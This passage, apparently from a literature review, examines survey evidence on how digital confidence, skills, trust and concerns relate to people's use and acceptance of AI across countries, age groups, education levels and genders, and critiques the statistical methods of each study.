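The age gap matches Bentley's finding that older people felt less confident, and the gap between occupations roughly fits the finding on salary. But the occupation gap could also exist because professionals have more work that a chatbot can do. People who speak a language other than English at home used generative AI more than English-only speakers did (58.8% compared with 41.4%), perhaps because it translates well.

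First Nations people were less likely to use it (36.6%), and the index suggests causes other than confidence. They scored 5.3 points below other Australians on digital ability, but 12.9 points below on access and 13.3 on affordability. A programme that only built confidence would not reduce the larger gaps in access and affordability.

The index recorded use, which doesn't show whether a 70-year-old who has never tried a chatbot is afraid of it or has no need for one. Hegarty and colleagues expect worry about scams and other harms to make people with limited confidence withdraw further from AI, which is close to Bentley's idea of spill-over.

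### Confidence, trust and attitudes

Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, analysed answers that 11,259 adults gave in autumn 2024. All of them used smart devices or AI applications. Respondents rated their trust in AI in general from 1 to 7. The researchers also measured two feelings that resemble digital confidence: competence, meaning whether new technologies left people feeling capable or insecure about their abilities, and AI self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they could learn to use new AI tools.

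The table shows how much higher trust was, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of competence or self-efficacy, with the study's other predictors held constant. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Country | People analysed | Competence | AI self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,267 | −0.02 | 0.20* |
| France | 523 | 0.04 | 0.17* |
| Germany | 504 | 0.02 | 0.15* |
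| Australia | 1,167 | 0.00 | 0.12* |
| Poland | 506 | −0.01 | 0.12* |
| South Africa | 1,231 | 0.07* | 0.11* |
| Ireland | 340 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Italy | 730 | 0.05 | 0.08* |
| Portugal | 1,312 | −0.02 | 0.07* |
| United States | 1,269 | 0.00 | 0.07* |
| Finland | 608 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japan | 1,053 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Competence predicted trust only in South Africa, and that result may be due to chance. If competence had no link with trust anywhere, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time.

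Self-efficacy significantly predicted trust in nine of the twelve countries, including Australia. The countries probably differ less than that count suggests, because all twelve estimates are positive. Ireland's estimate is larger than the United States', and it is not significant largely because the Irish sample was about a quarter of the size.

The coefficient of zero between competence and trust does not refute Bentley's claim, which was about attitudes, though the results seem to contradict each other. The regression also held constant how favourably people viewed AI. If feeling competent makes people like AI, and liking AI makes them trust it, then comparing people who like AI equally would hide a real effect of competence on trust.

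The study does show that confidence is a limited route to trust. There were only three countries where self-efficacy predicted trust in the companies that develop AI, and none where it predicted trust in the social media giants. Australians' feeling that technology brought them closer to other people predicted their trust in AI more than twice as strongly as self-efficacy did, at 0.30 against 0.12. Bentley's definition of digital confidence does not include that feeling.

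*Digital Skills and Employer Transparency* (*Informatics*, 2026) is a better test of the claim about attitudes. It uses a European Commission survey of 26,415 people, interviewed face to face in the 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. Many people did not answer every question, so the analyses used between 3,638 and 11,424 respondents. Respondents rated their own digital skills and said how far they agreed that robots and AI help people do their jobs, and that these technologies "steal people's jobs".

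Among Europeans, self-rated skill correlated at 0.50 with the belief that AI helps workers (25% of variation shared) and at −0.03 with the fear that it replaces them (less than 0.1%). People who rated their skills highly tended to hope for more from AI at work than others did, but were about as worried about it replacing workers. The same may be true of the confident people in Bentley's survey.

The correlation of 0.50 probably overstates how much general digital confidence affects attitudes to AI. The survey asked people about their skill with "the most recent digital technologies, including AI", so someone who already liked and used AI had a reason to rate their skills highly.

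The same study also found that workers who feared replacement tended to view AI at work more negatively, but the link was about half as strong among those whose employer had told them how it used digital technologies to manage the workplace (−0.12, against −0.26 among the rest). This was also a moderation result, and employers can provide this information without first making workers more confident.

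AI may in turn affect digital confidence. In October 2025 the Good Things Foundation reported, in *New research reveals Britain’s AI confidence gap risks leaving millions left behind*, that 38% of UK adults felt less confident going online since the rise of AI tools. People don't always remember accurately how their feelings have changed, but the figure is large enough to take seriously. If it is roughly right, some of the association between digital confidence and attitudes to AI in Bentley's survey could exist because AI had made some people less confident online.

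### Whether experience improves attitudes

Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland after the release of ChatGPT, though it should have risen if people generally warmed to AI as they got to know it. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, diagnosing an illness and releasing a prisoner.

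Across the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18.04% to 25.52%. By the second survey, about 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT.

The two Swiss surveys questioned different people, so they cannot show whether those who tried ChatGPT became more or less accepting. The fall in acceptance could have come mainly from people who had only read about AI, as Swiss news coverage of it had greatly increased. The decisions in the Swiss surveys were also much more serious than the everyday uses of AI in Bentley's survey, and someone who has seen a chatbot make mistakes in a holiday plan may not want one used in a parole hearing.

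The results by education level give Bentley's argument some support. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical, as one would expect if AI were following older patterns of disadvantage.

Digital literacy did not significantly predict acceptance in either survey. In 2023, each extra point of literacy was associated with 0.07 points more acceptance on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.15, so a small positive link remains possible. Baumann and colleagues measured literacy by familiarity with terms such as "phishing" and "cache", which is closer to awareness than to a sense of competence. They also controlled for education, which may have reduced the estimated link.

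In a much smaller study, *Patient Perspectives Towards Artificial Intelligence in Heart Failure Care*, Suepiantham and Katira (2025) collected complete paper questionnaires from 110 patients at a clinic in St Helens, England, between August 2024 and March 2025. More than two-thirds of the patients were 70 or older and 29% had no smartphone, so the study reached many people whom an online survey would miss.

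Of these patients, 38.1% were happy for their doctor to use AI in deciding treatment, and 18.2% were happy for AI to decide without a doctor. Smartphone owners were more willing to have AI adjust their treatment at home and to see a cardiologist less often as part of that arrangement. Their odds of giving a more accepting answer were 2.63 times those of other patients, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 5.77. Prior experience with AI did not predict any of the attitudes the researchers tested.

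Suepiantham and Katira suggest that using a smartphone builds confidence, which makes AI care more acceptable. That would fit Bentley's account, but they did not measure confidence. Smartphone ownership predicted only one of seven answers about AI, and they did not correct for running many tests. That answer was about care at home, and a patient without a smartphone might reasonably doubt that such care would work for them.

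The study's scale of prior experience recorded awareness and understanding of AI more than use, so the result can't show whether good experiences of AI improve people's opinion of it. On that scale, 46% of patients had only heard of AI, 32% did not know what it was, and 2% worked or studied in a related field.

Neither study tested Bentley's moderation result. To do that, researchers would need to measure everyday experience, general attitudes and digital confidence in the same people.

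### Women's confidence and women's concerns

Bentley's team found that women felt less confident with digital technology than men, which suggests one reason why women use AI less. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that women's concerns about AI's effects on society are also part of the explanation. Their data came from 9,172 respondents to the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

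This gap of about 5 percentage points widened to 9.3 among people worried about AI's effect on the environment and 16.8 among those worried about its effect on mental health. It reached 45.7 points among people who worried about mental health and rated their understanding of AI highly. If low confidence fully explained the gap, the gap should be small among people who feel they understand AI. However, the researchers excluded only groups of fewer than 50 people, so the 45.7-point figure may come from a small group.

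Stephany and Duszynski also trained statistical models to predict who used AI weekly, and concern about social risks contributed more to the predictions for women than for men. The models were not very accurate. Given one person who used AI weekly and one who did not, they would correctly identify the weekly user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The finding that better digital skills can widen the gender gap in AI use comes from people aged 18 to 35. The researchers matched 2023 respondents with different people of similar characteristics from 2024. When the 2024 respondent had higher digital literacy, AI use was higher by 27 percentage points among men (19% to 46%) and 13 among women (18% to 31%). When the 2024 respondent was instead more optimistic about AI's effect on society, AI use was higher by 16 points among men (22% to 38%) and 20 among women (14%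 to 34%).

"Digital literacy" here means how well people said they understood AI and could explain it, which is closer to confidence than to tested skill. The comparison therefore suggests that confidence about AI goes with more use among young men, and perhaps less strongly among young women. In the full sample, higher literacy went with more use for both sexes, and the comparison doesn't show that teaching women digital skills would put them at a disadvantage.

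The evidence for a difference between the sexes is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. The increase with literacy was statistically significant for men and not for women, but that does not show that the two increases differ. The matched men and women were not necessarily equally literate either, since "higher" meant only higher than the person they were matched with. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people who find AI useful may become less worried about it.

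Low confidence and concern can both contribute to the gender gap, and the same woman may doubt that she could use a chatbot well and object to what it does with her data. To separate the two effects, researchers could measure confidence, concerns and use in the same people, then check whether the gap disappears among men and women who are equally confident or only among those who are also equally concerned.
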